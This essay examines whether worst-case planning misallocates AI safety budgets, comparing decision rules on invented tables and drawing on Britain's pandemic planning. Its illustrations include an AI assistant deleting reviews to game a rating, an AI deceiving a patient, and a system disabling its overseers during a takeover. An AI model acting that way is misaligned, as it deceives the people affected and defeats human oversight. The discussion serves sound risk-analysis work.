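# When planning for the worst case misallocates AI safety effort

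## What worst-case planning means in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. The charitable foundations, research groups and government ministries that fund or direct this work have fixed budgets, few skilled staff and limited political attention. AI could go badly in several ways, and resources used against one danger are not available for the others. Worst-case planning is a common way to divide them. It allocates effort as if the most dangerous scenario under consideration were the one that will occur. Its supporters regard this as the cautious choice, but it gives up whatever the same money and people would have achieved against the other dangers.

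Much of the worry concerns misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A company might ask an AI assistant to raise its customer ratings, and the assistant might delete the bad reviews. The danger depends partly on how fast AI improves. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman too quickly for institutions to respond. A laboratory's system might match its engineers one week and redesign itself beyond their understanding the next. In a slow takeoff, powerful but weaker AI transforms the world before far superhuman AI arrives. Companies and armies might spend ten years handing work to systems that people can still mostly check. A slow takeoff can end in gradual failure, a catastrophe that builds from many smaller losses of control or influence, with no single decisive event. Courts, banks and ministries might each hand decisions to AI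 for sensible local reasons until nobody could take them back.

Some of the work against these dangers is governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, such as a law that requires developers to report dangerous incidents. Some is incremental oversight, meaning testing, monitoring, auditing and training improvements that reduce risk step by step without a guarantee for far superhuman AI. One example is using an AI model to flag suspicious actions by another. Other researchers look for methods that would keep even far superhuman AI to its intended aims, and this work seems most urgent if takeoff is fast.

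### Three meanings of "conservative"

People defend worst-case planning as conservative, and they use that word for at least three different things.

A planner can be conservative about facts by assuming that they are worse than the best estimate. In *Which Future?*, Michael Nielsen (2026) recounts how the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons, but it produced 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. An official who had drawn the danger zone for 15 megatons, despite the designers' estimate, would have been conservative about facts. A planner can also be conservative about outcomes and choose the action whose worst result is least bad, a rule called maximin. Or the planner can distrust the assumptions themselves and choose an action that does tolerably if they are wrong. Minimax regret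 is one precise version of this approach.

These can recommend different actions. Suppose a foundation can make one of three grants of equal size. With no grant at all, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 5% in a fast takeoff and 20% in a slow one, so the fast takeoff is the more dangerous scenario. With each grant the chances, in invented numbers, would be:

| Grant | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
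|---|---|---|
| Research on far superhuman AI | 30% | 20% |
| Half research, half oversight and governance | 24% | 45% |
| Oversight and governance | 18% | 70% |

A foundation that assumes the worse facts considers only the fast takeoff and funds the research, which gives a 30% chance in that case. A foundation that wants the least bad worst outcome compares the lowest figure in each row (20 for research, 24 for the split, and 18 for oversight and governance) and splits the money. A foundation that fears its assumptions are wrong compares how far each grant could fall short of the best one available. The research could fall short by 50 points, the split by 25, and the oversight and governance grant by only 12, so it funds oversight and governance. Their choices differ just as much if the money can be divided in any proportion and the results change proportionally. The foundation that assumes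 the worse facts then gives research the whole budget, the one that guards against the worst outcome gives it about 84%, and the one that guards against wrong assumptions gives it about 19%.

Worst-case planning is conservative about facts. People often defend it as though it also secured the least bad worst outcome, and sometimes it does. If the research also helped enough in a slow takeoff to raise the 20% to 35%, the research grant would have the best worst outcome of the three. At 20%, the foundation's worst outcome occurs in the slow takeoff, the scenario it decided not to plan for. Whether worst-case planning secures the least bad worst outcome therefore depends largely on how useful work aimed at the most dangerous scenario would be in milder ones.

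### Where the default came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early and influential version of the argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He argued that a conservative forecast and a conservative decision can be opposites. To be conservative, someone estimating a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, a cautious forecaster assumes that AI will take months or years to pass the human level and that somebody can shut it down if the first version goes wrong, while a cautious designer assumes that it will take weeks or hours and that the first version must contain no unrecoverable error.

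Yudkowsky had two reasons for planning like the engineer. The first was that an AI that stays friendly with advanced nanotechnology at its command will probably stay friendly in charge of traffic lights, while the reverse may not hold, just as a bridge built for tanks will hold a minivan but a bridge built for minivans may not hold a tank. Applied to the foundation's choice, this means the 20% is really a much larger number. The second was that a traffic system endangers a few million drivers and pedestrians, while a far superhuman AI could affect billions of lives and everything that comes after. He reckoned that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the superhuman AI deserves as much weight as the certainty of the traffic system. He didn't endorse the strict arithmetic, but he still concluded that planners should weigh stakes as well as probabilities.

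He also warned that engineering assumptions can be so conservative that the problem becomes impossible, and he recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little". He thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. A funder who shares that forecast has little need for a worst-case rule, because the most dangerous scenario is also the expected one. The rule changes decisions only for funders who think a fast takeoff is less likely than the alternatives.

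A later post, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, reuses the toll bridge example against machine-learning researchers who put the chance of disaster at 10% or more and carry on as usual. This use is more modest than it may seem, because the post's author thought disaster very likely and added that extinction from AI should not get major attention if it were very unlikely.

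Meanwhile, MIRI had also found support for worst-case planning in computer security. In *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, MIRI followed the security expert Bruce Schneier in asking how a thing will fail, whereas most engineers ask how it will work. For example, a patient might ask an AI that only predicts well and answers questions in text for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI might reply that death is near and unavoidable, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

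In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, Yudkowsky distinguished this habit from merely imagining more attacks. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the password file, while one with the security mindset stops assuming that nobody can read the file and stores the passwords only in a scrambled form that a thief cannot simply read. For AI, the assumption to remove is about how fast the system will improve. When someone doubted that an AI could gain power overnight, Yudkowsky answered, "It shouldn't be your job to guess how fast the AGI might improve!" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He suggested measuring the system's improvement and, if it exceeds a set amount, suspending the system until a programmer has checked its progress.

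This is conservatism about assumptions, and as an argument about design it seems right. The suspension rule protects people in a fast takeoff and does little harm in a slow one. The argument applies poorly to budgets because, although a single system can be safe at either speed, money a foundation spends preparing for one speed is unavailable for the other. If the foundation funds only work that is useful in a fast takeoff, it is betting on the speed of takeoff, which Yudkowsky told the doubter not to do.

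### Irreversibility and the single try

The strongest argument for worst-case planning is that some failures are permanent. The Arbital article *AI safety mindset* contrasts such failures with bugs in a word processor. Fixing every exotic bug there may be a poor use of limited resources, since the developers can wait for a customer to complain. Engineers can't wait for a space probe or a reactor's control rods to fail before fixing a problem.

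Yudkowsky made the fullest version of this argument in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans). The engineers of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars, foresaw that something might go wrong and built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact with the lander. NASA also lost contact with Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and collected in its feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, which tests on Earth could not faithfully reproduce.

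On this argument, AI has a worse version of the same problem. People can learn only from experiments that would not kill everyone if they failed, so they must study systems too weak to take over and then apply the lessons to systems that are strong enough. A strong system can also work out that it is able to take over. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

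Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, had already accepted part of this and qualified the rest. He defined the first critical try as the first moment when AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He noted that the lack of a second chance is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. People drink from new bottles of water, for example, even though they would get no second try if one contained poison. Researchers can still learn from smaller failures, for instance by catching an AI in an attempted takeover. Engineers also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions close enough to the real ones. The main question is whether such conditions exist for far superhuman AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called this a quantitative disagreement about how much the lessons transfer, and thought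 the essay did not specify the amount. That seems fair, though nobody else has specified it either.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the transfer, it does not follow that a budget should favour the fast takeoff, because humanity could permanently lose power in a slower one too. Carlsmith distinguished takeover by one AI system, takeover by many systems that coordinate, and cases in which many systems grab power separately, over a short or long period. Humanity ends up equally powerless in all of them. Yudkowsky himself insists that his argument does not depend on an instant takeover. He points out that German battalions crossed into France one after another in 1940, and the French still had no time to rebuild the Maginot Line, their chain of border forts, in the right place.

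So the lack of a second try is a reason for great care about every danger whose outcome would be permanent, including gradual failure. Justifying worst-case planning takes a further premise, and the most promising one is about time. If AI systems grab power separately over years, people have longer to notice and correct each case, as Carlsmith observes, whereas in a fast takeoff they can use only what was prepared beforehand. This is a serious reason to prepare early for a fast takeoff. It is also a claim about where effort changes the outcome, so a planner has to check it against the chance that people will use the extra years badly.

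### The charge against the default

An early objection came from a researcher commenting on the Arbital article. In ordinary security work, the choice is between extra effort and failure, but in AI safety, the commenter wrote, it is between "failing because of X" and "failing because of Y". X might be a safety method that makes AI a hundred times as expensive to run, which the commenter thought a likely deal-breaker. Y might be a subtler flaw that troubles someone with the security mindset. Prioritizing Y requires arguing that humanity is doomed without more work on it, or that it is much more likely than X or easier to fix. The commenter thought nobody had really made that argument, and that the attempts relied on implausible forecasts of fast takeoff.

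Critics argue that worst-case planning moves scarce effort towards one scenario and may leave more likely or more tractable dangers uncovered. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky's early analysis neglected the political process, in a critique that Yudkowsky (2003) quoted and answered on a mailing list. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not any AI escapes control. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, judged AI takeover about three times less likely if people get three years to work with near-human systems first. The commenter considered the value of extra work during those years a crux, and a plan that assumes a fast takeoff leaves that work out.

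None of this proves that the default has misdirected money. People who believe in the most dangerous scenario can still spend money in different ways. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky described a strategy of gathering people who could map the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. In April 2026, he published an essay titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He still feared superintelligence, but his idea of what might help had plainly widened.

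People also disagree about how much worst-case planning diverts resources from other risks. A commenter on the *Four mindset disagreements* post argued that a conservative policymaker takes strange risks seriously but does not "commit all your resources to addressing Weird Risk One" when another risk, or ordinary life, may need them. Yet the commenter guessed that the harm from drawing resources away from other huge risks was probably a second-order matter. That could be true for a funder with plenty of money and few good projects, but it is almost certainly false for a ministry with six qualified staff.

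A planner first chooses the scenarios and compares the choices that different decision rules lead to across them. The planner then asks whether a worst-case rule suits the policy in question and where extra effort would change the outcome. The next step is to consider whether defaulting to the worst case has left too little effort for incremental oversight, governance and protection against gradual failure. Finally, the planner tests the whole plan against many futures before judging whether the caution was worthwhile.

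## Choosing the scenarios: the lesson of Britain's pandemic plan

A foundation can compare its grants only across the futures it has listed. In the earlier example it listed two, a fast takeoff and a slow one, and all three ways of being conservative used that list as given. Choosing the list, or scenario set, is therefore the first step in dividing a budget, and no decision rule applied later can make up for a bad list.

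Britain prepared for a pandemic by planning for one severe scenario instead of a range of them. Officials had treated pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk since 2005, and by 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Heather Hallett (2024), chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has legal power to compel evidence, concluded in *Module 1 report* that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

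### Two diseases, one pandemic

British officials described each national risk with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", one that was severe but plausible. They left out anything too unlikely, which in 2014 and 2016 meant anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. They also wanted each scenario to be representative, so that preparing for it would also prepare the country for similar emergencies.

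The 2019 assessment had two scenarios for human infectious diseases. In one, an influenza pandemic made half the population, or 32.8 million people, ill and killed 820,000. In the other, an outbreak of some other new disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. There was no scenario in between. The health department had modelled the smaller outbreak on SARS, a respiratory disease that spread in 2002 and 2003. Its expert committee had called such an event likely but warned that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that.

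The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and rested on similar figures. Its planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms. Of those with symptoms, 1% to 4% would need hospital care, and 2.5% would die if no treatment worked. Hallett calculates that this would mean up to 837,500 deaths among the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020. The planners aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

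Britain's planners aimed to cope with a pandemic because they thought they could do little else. They expected that nobody could contain a new virus, abroad or on arrival, and that local measures would not reliably buy time. The officials who wrote the influenza scenario also left out the effect of any countermeasures because they thought it too hard to predict. But they assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people whom a patient might have infected) would bring the small outbreak under control. This was the only scenario for which they had planned tracing, and it would require very little.

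| | Contact tracing helps | Nothing slows the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | No scenario | Influenza |
| Small outbreak | SARS-like disease | No scenario |

Covid-19 belonged in the top left cell. When it arrived, Britain had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could quickly expand, and no plans for border screening or quarantine on a large scale. Ministers had not worked out when a lockdown might become necessary or what it would do to people, and the Treasury had no plan for paying for one. National output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Britain may not have had a plan even for the SARS scenario. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, the government did not produce one, and Hallett is not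 satisfied that it ever existed.

British officials virtually abandoned their 2011 influenza strategy when the pandemic came, though they had expected it to work for other diseases too ("ready for flu, ready for anything"). Their reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's argument that a bridge that holds a tank will hold a minivan. Tanks and minivans differ mainly in weight, while diseases differ in how they spread and in what stops them. Preparing for the worst case covers milder cases only if they are smaller amounts of the same problem. Before assuming that preparations for a fast AI takeoff will also cover a slow one, a planner has to find out whether the slow one is a milder version of the fast one or a different kind of problem.

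### What the government changed

Hallett recommended that the British governments stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each kind of risk and assess a wider range. She also wanted them to consider prevention, how emergencies combine, long-term risks, effects on vulnerable people, and what the country can actually do.

In its January 2025 reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one such scenario "in isolation", and said its guidance already required departments to consider several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general response capabilities, and promised to try a method based on preparedness instead of likelihood by 2026. That July, the Cabinet Office said in *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) that it had begun developing the trial with the Royal Academy of Engineering and would start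 reviewing its whole method late in the year.

The pandemic plan itself has changed more. In March 2026, the UK Government replaced its influenza strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026), and it now plans around five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The pandemic in the public risk register is now "disease X", an unknown pathogen. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the scenario still assumes that half the population falls ill, though the true share could be higher or lower.

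In July 2026, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) still described one reasonable worst case for each risk. The Cabinet Office was reviewing whether to consider several, with changes to follow from 2027, at least two and a half years after Hallett's recommendation. Keeping a benchmark is defensible, because somebody has to decide how many hospital beds are enough. One severe scenario can help planners decide the size of a capability they already know they need, but it is a poor way to discover which capabilities they have forgotten.

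### Which mistake Britain made

Britain could have made two separate mistakes, planning for only one scenario and planning for the worst one. Its experience can't show that planning for the most likely pandemic would have worked better than planning for the most severe one, because influenza fit both descriptions. It was the deadliest disease on the list, and officials thought it was also the most likely to cause a pandemic. A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, based on the three that occurred in the twentieth century. A planner who considered only probability would have chosen influenza too.

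Hallett wants planners to give likelihood less weight and to consider scenarios beyond the reasonable worst case. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told her that it was a mistake to focus on likelihood, since a very unlikely event with a huge impact still has that impact if it happens. A supporter of worst-case planning for AI could fairly cite both of them.

The evidence that Britain relied too heavily on one scenario is much stronger. Outbreaks of SARS and of MERS, a related disease, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and Hallett calls its absence from the assessments a fundamental error. The Royal Academy of Engineering and several of the government's scientific advisers also favoured a range of scenarios. But nobody has shown how many lives planning for a wider range would have saved, and Hallett claims only that Britain might have avoided some of the harm.

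Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the risk assessments, offered a practical defence. She told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to work through several pandemics. Small AI safety funders have the same problem. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, suggested a way round it when he said that planners need capabilities that are useful in many emergencies, because they can't keep a specific response ready for each. Planners can find those capabilities by working through a long list of short scenarios, which takes little work. Detailed planning takes much more, so they can save it for a few scenarios.

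British officials also made a mistake that does count against one form of worst-case planning. They based their plan on the assumption that nothing would slow the virus. That conservative assumption about the facts is reasonable for estimating how bad a pandemic could get, but it left prevention out of the plan. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, traced the neglect of prevention to this largely unmitigated scenario. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid arrived, thought it a much bigger error than choosing influenza, though he had run the department for about eighteen months and had some reason to blame a doctrine he had inherited. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed, because a country also needs a plan for when everything else has failed. Similarly, an AI safety funder who assumes that monitoring will fail against far superhuman systems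 has no reason to pay for it, and may never find out where it would have worked.

The worst-case figure also didn't make ministers cautious once the virus was spreading. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett later found that all four British governments knew that up to 80% of people might catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, and that they still wasted February 2020. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* includes an explanation that Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, gave the inquiry. He thought the government had worried too much about whether the worst case would occur and too little about what was likely. This is one official's account, and it concerns the response, not the preparations, but it fits a warning from Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of Britain's handling of swine flu.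 She feared that people would read the reasonable worst case as a prediction, and people who do so can also dismiss it as a bad one.

Britain improvised a response after the pandemic began, with heavy losses, whereas people in a fast takeoff might have no time to improvise. That is a good reason for a funder to include a fast takeoff among its scenarios, but it does not justify planning for that scenario alone.

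### Twelve scenarios out of fifteen

Adding scenarios does not by itself solve the problem. In the mid-2000s the United States drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios, and officials used them to list the capabilities the country needed. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards it at the expense of other threats. The scenarios also stayed fixed and kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

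An American official of the time might reasonably have wanted terrorism to count for most. But if every scenario counts equally, having 12 terrorism scenarios out of 15 gives terrorism 80% of the weight without anyone having to defend that number. An AI funder would have the same problem if it asked staff for 15 frightening scenarios and 12 of them were about a laboratory losing control of its newest model.

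### Building a set for AI

Mengesha and colleagues, who used their own set to rate government capabilities in a small pilot, recommend choosing the axes before the stories. An axis is a feature that can go either way, such as whether anyone intends the harm. Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, and the planner finds a scenario for every one. With three axes suited to dividing an AI safety budget, and invented examples, the set might look like this:

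| Speed | Harm intended? | Actors | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | One | A general uses military AI to seize the government in a weekend |
| Sudden | Yes | Many | Criminal gangs use a newly released model to attack hospitals in the same week |
| Sudden | No | One | A laboratory's system redesigns itself and disables the people who could stop it |
| Sudden | No | Many | Rival armies' AI systems react to one another and turn a border incident into a war |
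| Gradual | Yes | One | A ruling party uses AI surveillance to remove its opponents over ten years |
| Gradual | Yes | Many | Companies use AI lobbyists to weaken their regulators until none can enforce a rule |
| Gradual | No | One | One company's assistant slowly skews the advice that ministers receive |
| Gradual | No | Many | Courts, banks and ministries hand over decisions until nobody can take them back |

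The usual worst case in AI safety, a fast takeoff with a misaligned system, is one row of the table. The combinations for which it is hard to think of a scenario are often the most useful, because a planner who starts from stories would probably have missed them. If British officials had asked for a disease in each cell of the smaller table above, someone would have had to describe a pandemic that contact tracing could slow.

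The planner should also write down what each scenario assumes about the response. Hallett found that British assessments did not always state this, and the omission would not have been visible from the axes alone. One remedy is to describe each scenario twice, once with no countermeasures and once with the best ones people could plausibly have ready. The difference between the two versions gives a first hint of where preparation might help.

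The planner then records what they left out and why, so that readers can correct for those choices. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of axes limits what they can find, and that another team would choose differently. Where possible, they preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm, which makes gradual failures easier to miss. When several scenarios fitted one combination, they chose the most severe. Their four classes of threat, with eight combinations each, would make 32 scenarios, but their full matrix has 28, so some combinations apparently went unfilled. They also report that their scenarios fit a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

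Planners can also leave out the worst case. Britain's 2026 risk register treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and considers sudden harm from AI mainly through other risks, such as cyberattacks. Its readers could overlook a sudden loss of control, which many AI safety funders treat as the main concern.

Planners can fill in all eight combinations without treating them as equally likely or equally bad. A planner who thinks the fast takeoff deserves half the budget can give it an explicit weight, which colleagues can dispute. Without weights, the make-up of the list determines the priorities, as it did in the American case.

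A set probably needs more work if:

- every scenario starts with the same trigger, such as a breakthrough at one laboratory;
- one remedy works in all of them, in which case the set cannot help anyone choose between remedies;
- two features always appear together although they could vary separately, as pandemic scale and the failure of contact tracing did in Britain;
- a scenario assumes that nothing can help, and nobody has checked;
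- the funder's existing programme looks useful in every row;
- nobody has changed the set for years, or agreed what event would prompt a change.

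## Comparing decision rules on one table

After choosing its scenarios, a foundation still needs a rule for turning the results across them into one decision. Maximin, minimax regret and expected value are three such rules, and they can lead people who agree on every number to different decisions.

Suppose a foundation is planning for three scenarios: a sudden takeover, in which a misaligned system seizes control before anyone can respond; a gradual failure; and a slow takeoff with visible faults, in which AI systems misbehave openly enough for people to notice and correct them. The foundation can put all its effort into preparing for the sudden takeover (option A), spread it across all three scenarios (B), or put it all into the other two (C). The table gives the percentage chance of a good outcome, using invented numbers.

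| Option | Sudden takeover | Gradual failure | Slow takeoff with visible faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all effort on sudden takeover | 12 | 40 | 60 |
| B: mixed | 10 | 65 | 80 |
| C: all effort on the other two | 5 | 70 | 82 |

### Three formulas

In the formulas, v(a, s) is the chance of a good outcome if the foundation chooses option a and scenario s occurs.

With maximin, the foundation finds the lowest entry in each row and chooses the option whose lowest entry is highest:

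maxₐ minₛ v(a, s)

The worst-case rule selects A because its lowest entry is 12, while the lowest entries for the other two options are 10 and 5. Compared with B, A scores 2 points higher in a sudden takeover, but 25 points lower in a gradual failure and 20 points lower in the slow takeoff.

Minimax regret uses gaps instead of the entries themselves. Regret is the gap, in a given scenario, between what an option achieves and what the best available option would have achieved. The foundation finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option for which it is smallest:

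minₐ maxₛ [best(s) − v(a, s)]

Here best(s) is the highest entry in the scenario's column, which is 12, 70 or 82.

| Option | Regret in sudden takeover | Regret in gradual failure | Regret in slow takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The foundation now chooses B, which is never the best option but is never more than 5 points behind it.

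Expected value is the average of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability, p(s). The foundation chooses the option with the highest average:

maxₐ Σₛ p(s) v(a, s)

If a sudden takeover has probability p and the other two scenarios share the rest equally, the averages are 12p + 50(1 − p) for A, 10p + 72.5(1 − p) for B and 5p + 76(1 − p) for C. A is best only if p is above about 0.92, B if p is between about 0.41 and 0.92, and C if p is below about 0.41.

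The equal split hardly affects the case against A. B beats A however the foundation divides the remaining probability, unless the probability of a sudden takeover is above about 0.91. The split matters more for the choice between B and C, because it determines where between 0.29 and 0.50 B overtakes C as the probability of a sudden takeover rises. A foundation can therefore use expected value without an exact probability, as long as it can say which range the probability falls in.

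Worst-case planning, which treats the sudden takeover as certain, also leads to A. It gives the same result as maximin in this table because every entry in the first column is lower than every entry in the other columns. The two rules gave different results in the earlier example of three grants.

### Whether effort moves the worst case

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, studied these rules for infrastructure such as power stations. They describe a "disaster" scenario in which every option does badly and costs are higher than in any other scenario. A planner who uses minimax cost (maximin applied to costs) then chooses based on that scenario alone, even if the options barely differ there. They don't think it's sensible to give up large improvements in most scenarios for a tiny one in the disaster. The foundation makes this trade when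 it picks A.

A scenario may be bad partly for reasons the decision can't affect. For example, British homes might switch to hydrogen heating, which would require expensive new infrastructure. If a planner used minimax cost to decide how much electricity generation to build, the answer would depend on that expense, even though no decision about generation can change it. The foundation could have the same problem if it added a fourth scenario in which the chance of a good outcome is 3% whatever it does. The lowest entry in every row would become 3, so A, B and C would tie under maximin. Regret in the new scenario would be zero for every option, so minimax regret would still lead to B, and the ranking by expected value wouldn't change either.

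Anderson and Zachary compared minimax cost and minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing all six costs independently from between 0 and 1. Minimax cost gave an expected cost of 12/35, or 0.3429, and minimax regret gave 0.3286 in simulation. Always choosing the option with the lowest average cost would give 0.325, the best possible result in this test, so minimax regret closes about four fifths of the gap between minimax cost and the best result. The test suits minimax regret because it scores the rules by average cost and makes the scenarios equally likely, so ignoring probabilities does little harm. But it also helps minimax cost by drawing both scenarios' costs from the same range. Minimax cost would do worse if one scenario were always a disaster.

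Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) ran into a similar problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, where they trained software agents to find their way through mazes designed by another program. When they rewarded the designer for making the agent fail, it could produce mazes with unreachable goals, from which the agent learned nothing. They then rewarded the designer for the gap between the agent's score and a second agent's score in the same maze. Impossible mazes now earned no reward because both agents failed, and the designer produced mazes that were hard but solvable.

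They also proved that, if the payoffs for success and failure are far enough apart and one strategy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects a strategy that does so. An AI safety funder probably has no such strategy, because money spent on one scenario can't be spent on another. The hopeless maze is the useful part of the comparison, because it illustrates that a scenario deserves effort when somebody could do better in it, not just because it is terrible.

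Suppose research on sudden takeover works much better than in the table, so that A's first entry is 45 instead of 12. B's regret in a sudden takeover would then be 35 and C's would be 40, while A's largest regret would still be 30. Minimax regret would therefore also favour A, as would expected value if the probability of a sudden takeover is above about 0.39. Maximin would favour A by 30 points instead of 2. The case for A depends mainly on this one entry, so a planner has to estimate how far extra effort would raise it.

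Minimax regret leads to A whenever that entry is above 40, even if a sudden takeover has one chance in a million. By expected value, even if the research guaranteed a good outcome in a sudden takeover, A would be the best choice only if the takeover's probability were above about 21%. A foundation that believes the probability is 5% can't justify A by expected value, however well the research works.

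Supporters of maximin might defend it as risk aversion. Anderson and Zachary show that expected utility becomes minimax cost as a planner's risk aversion grows without limit. Risk aversion makes sense for money, because losing a second million can hurt more than losing the first. It is harder to apply to this table, where every entry is a chance of the same good outcome. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, points out that a planner who uses known probabilities and faces only two possible results should choose the option that makes the better result more likely. If a sudden takeover has a probability of 50% and the other two scenarios have 25% each, A gives an overall chance of 31% and B gives 41%. Someone who accepts those figures and wants a good outcome has no reason to pick A, unless failure is worse in some scenarios than in others.

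A supporter of worst-case planning can still reject the probabilities. Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to results. AI safety often looks like this, which is the best reason to consider rules that don't use probabilities.

### How few scenarios decide

Doing without probabilities makes the choice of scenarios matter more. Anderson and Zachary prove that, when a decision consists of n quantities that can vary continuously, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer under either minimax rule. The result requires a single best answer and some conditions on the shape of the costs. A foundation dividing a fixed budget among k programmes chooses only k − 1 shares, because the last programme gets whatever is left, so at most k scenarios determine its answer. If it has two programmes and uses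 the eight scenarios from the earlier set, at least six of them have no effect on the result.

In 2015 National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It priced unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. It considered five main scenarios and 14 variations on them, such as a more severe winter. Anderson and Zachary found that two of the 19 scenarios, both variations, determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. National Grid could have changed the other 17 without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two. After seeing their analysis, National Grid checked its later recommendation in more detail, and it held up. But in 2021 the government's expert panel was still worried about how extreme the two deciding scenarios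 were.

The limit of n + 1 doesn't apply when the choice is between separate packages. Anderson and Zachary constructed a case with five scenarios in which a planner could accept or reject each of three projects. With all five scenarios, minimax regret led the planner to accept no projects. Removing any one scenario changed the answer, and each removal gave a different selection. In the foundation's table, maximin depends only on the first column. Minimax regret gives B from the first two columns, but gives C if the foundation deletes the sudden takeover scenario.

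Maximin and minimax regret remove one problem with the American planning scenarios, where terrorism got most of the weight because so many of the scenarios were about it. Under either rule, repeating a scenario doesn't change the result. But a single badly drawn scenario can determine the whole budget, and arguing about how extreme it should be is a lot like arguing about its probability. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

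Their remedy is to let planners use partial judgments about probability. Planners might agree that each extreme scenario is less likely than the ordinary one it modifies, and then choose the option that does best under the least favourable probabilities consistent with that judgment. In the foundation's case, even a very weak judgment changes the decision. Suppose the foundation says only that a sudden takeover has a probability of at most 90%. Under the least favourable probabilities this allows, the chance of a good outcome is 14.8% with A, 15.5% with B and 11.5% with C, so the cautious choice is now B. A supporter of A has to hold that nobody can rule out a probability above 90%, which is a strong claim about any forecast of AI.

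### Options that nobody chooses

Minimax regret also has a serious defect, which we can show by adding an option to the original table. Option D puts all the effort into the slow takeoff with visible faults. It gives 0% in a sudden takeover, 40% in a gradual failure and 90% in the slow takeoff.

| Option | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
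| C | 7 | 8 |
| D | – | 30 |

The foundation rejects D but switches from B to C, even though the results for B and C haven't changed. D raises the best result in the third column from 82 to 90, so B now falls 10 points short of the best there and C falls 8 short.

The regret rule violates a principle economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option shouldn't change the choice unless the planner chooses the new option. Maximin satisfies it because each option's lowest entry stays the same whatever else is available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) draws the same contrast between regret and a more general form of maximin that uses a range of probabilities.

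Anderson and Zachary prove that the defect is widespread. If an option is the only best one in some scenario, adding another option with suitable numbers can make it the minimax regret choice. An applicant could switch the foundation's choice from B to A by submitting a proposal that promised 41% in a sudden takeover and 10% in each of the other scenarios. This would raise B's largest regret to 31 and C's to 36, while A's would stay at 30, so the foundation would turn down the proposal and fund A.

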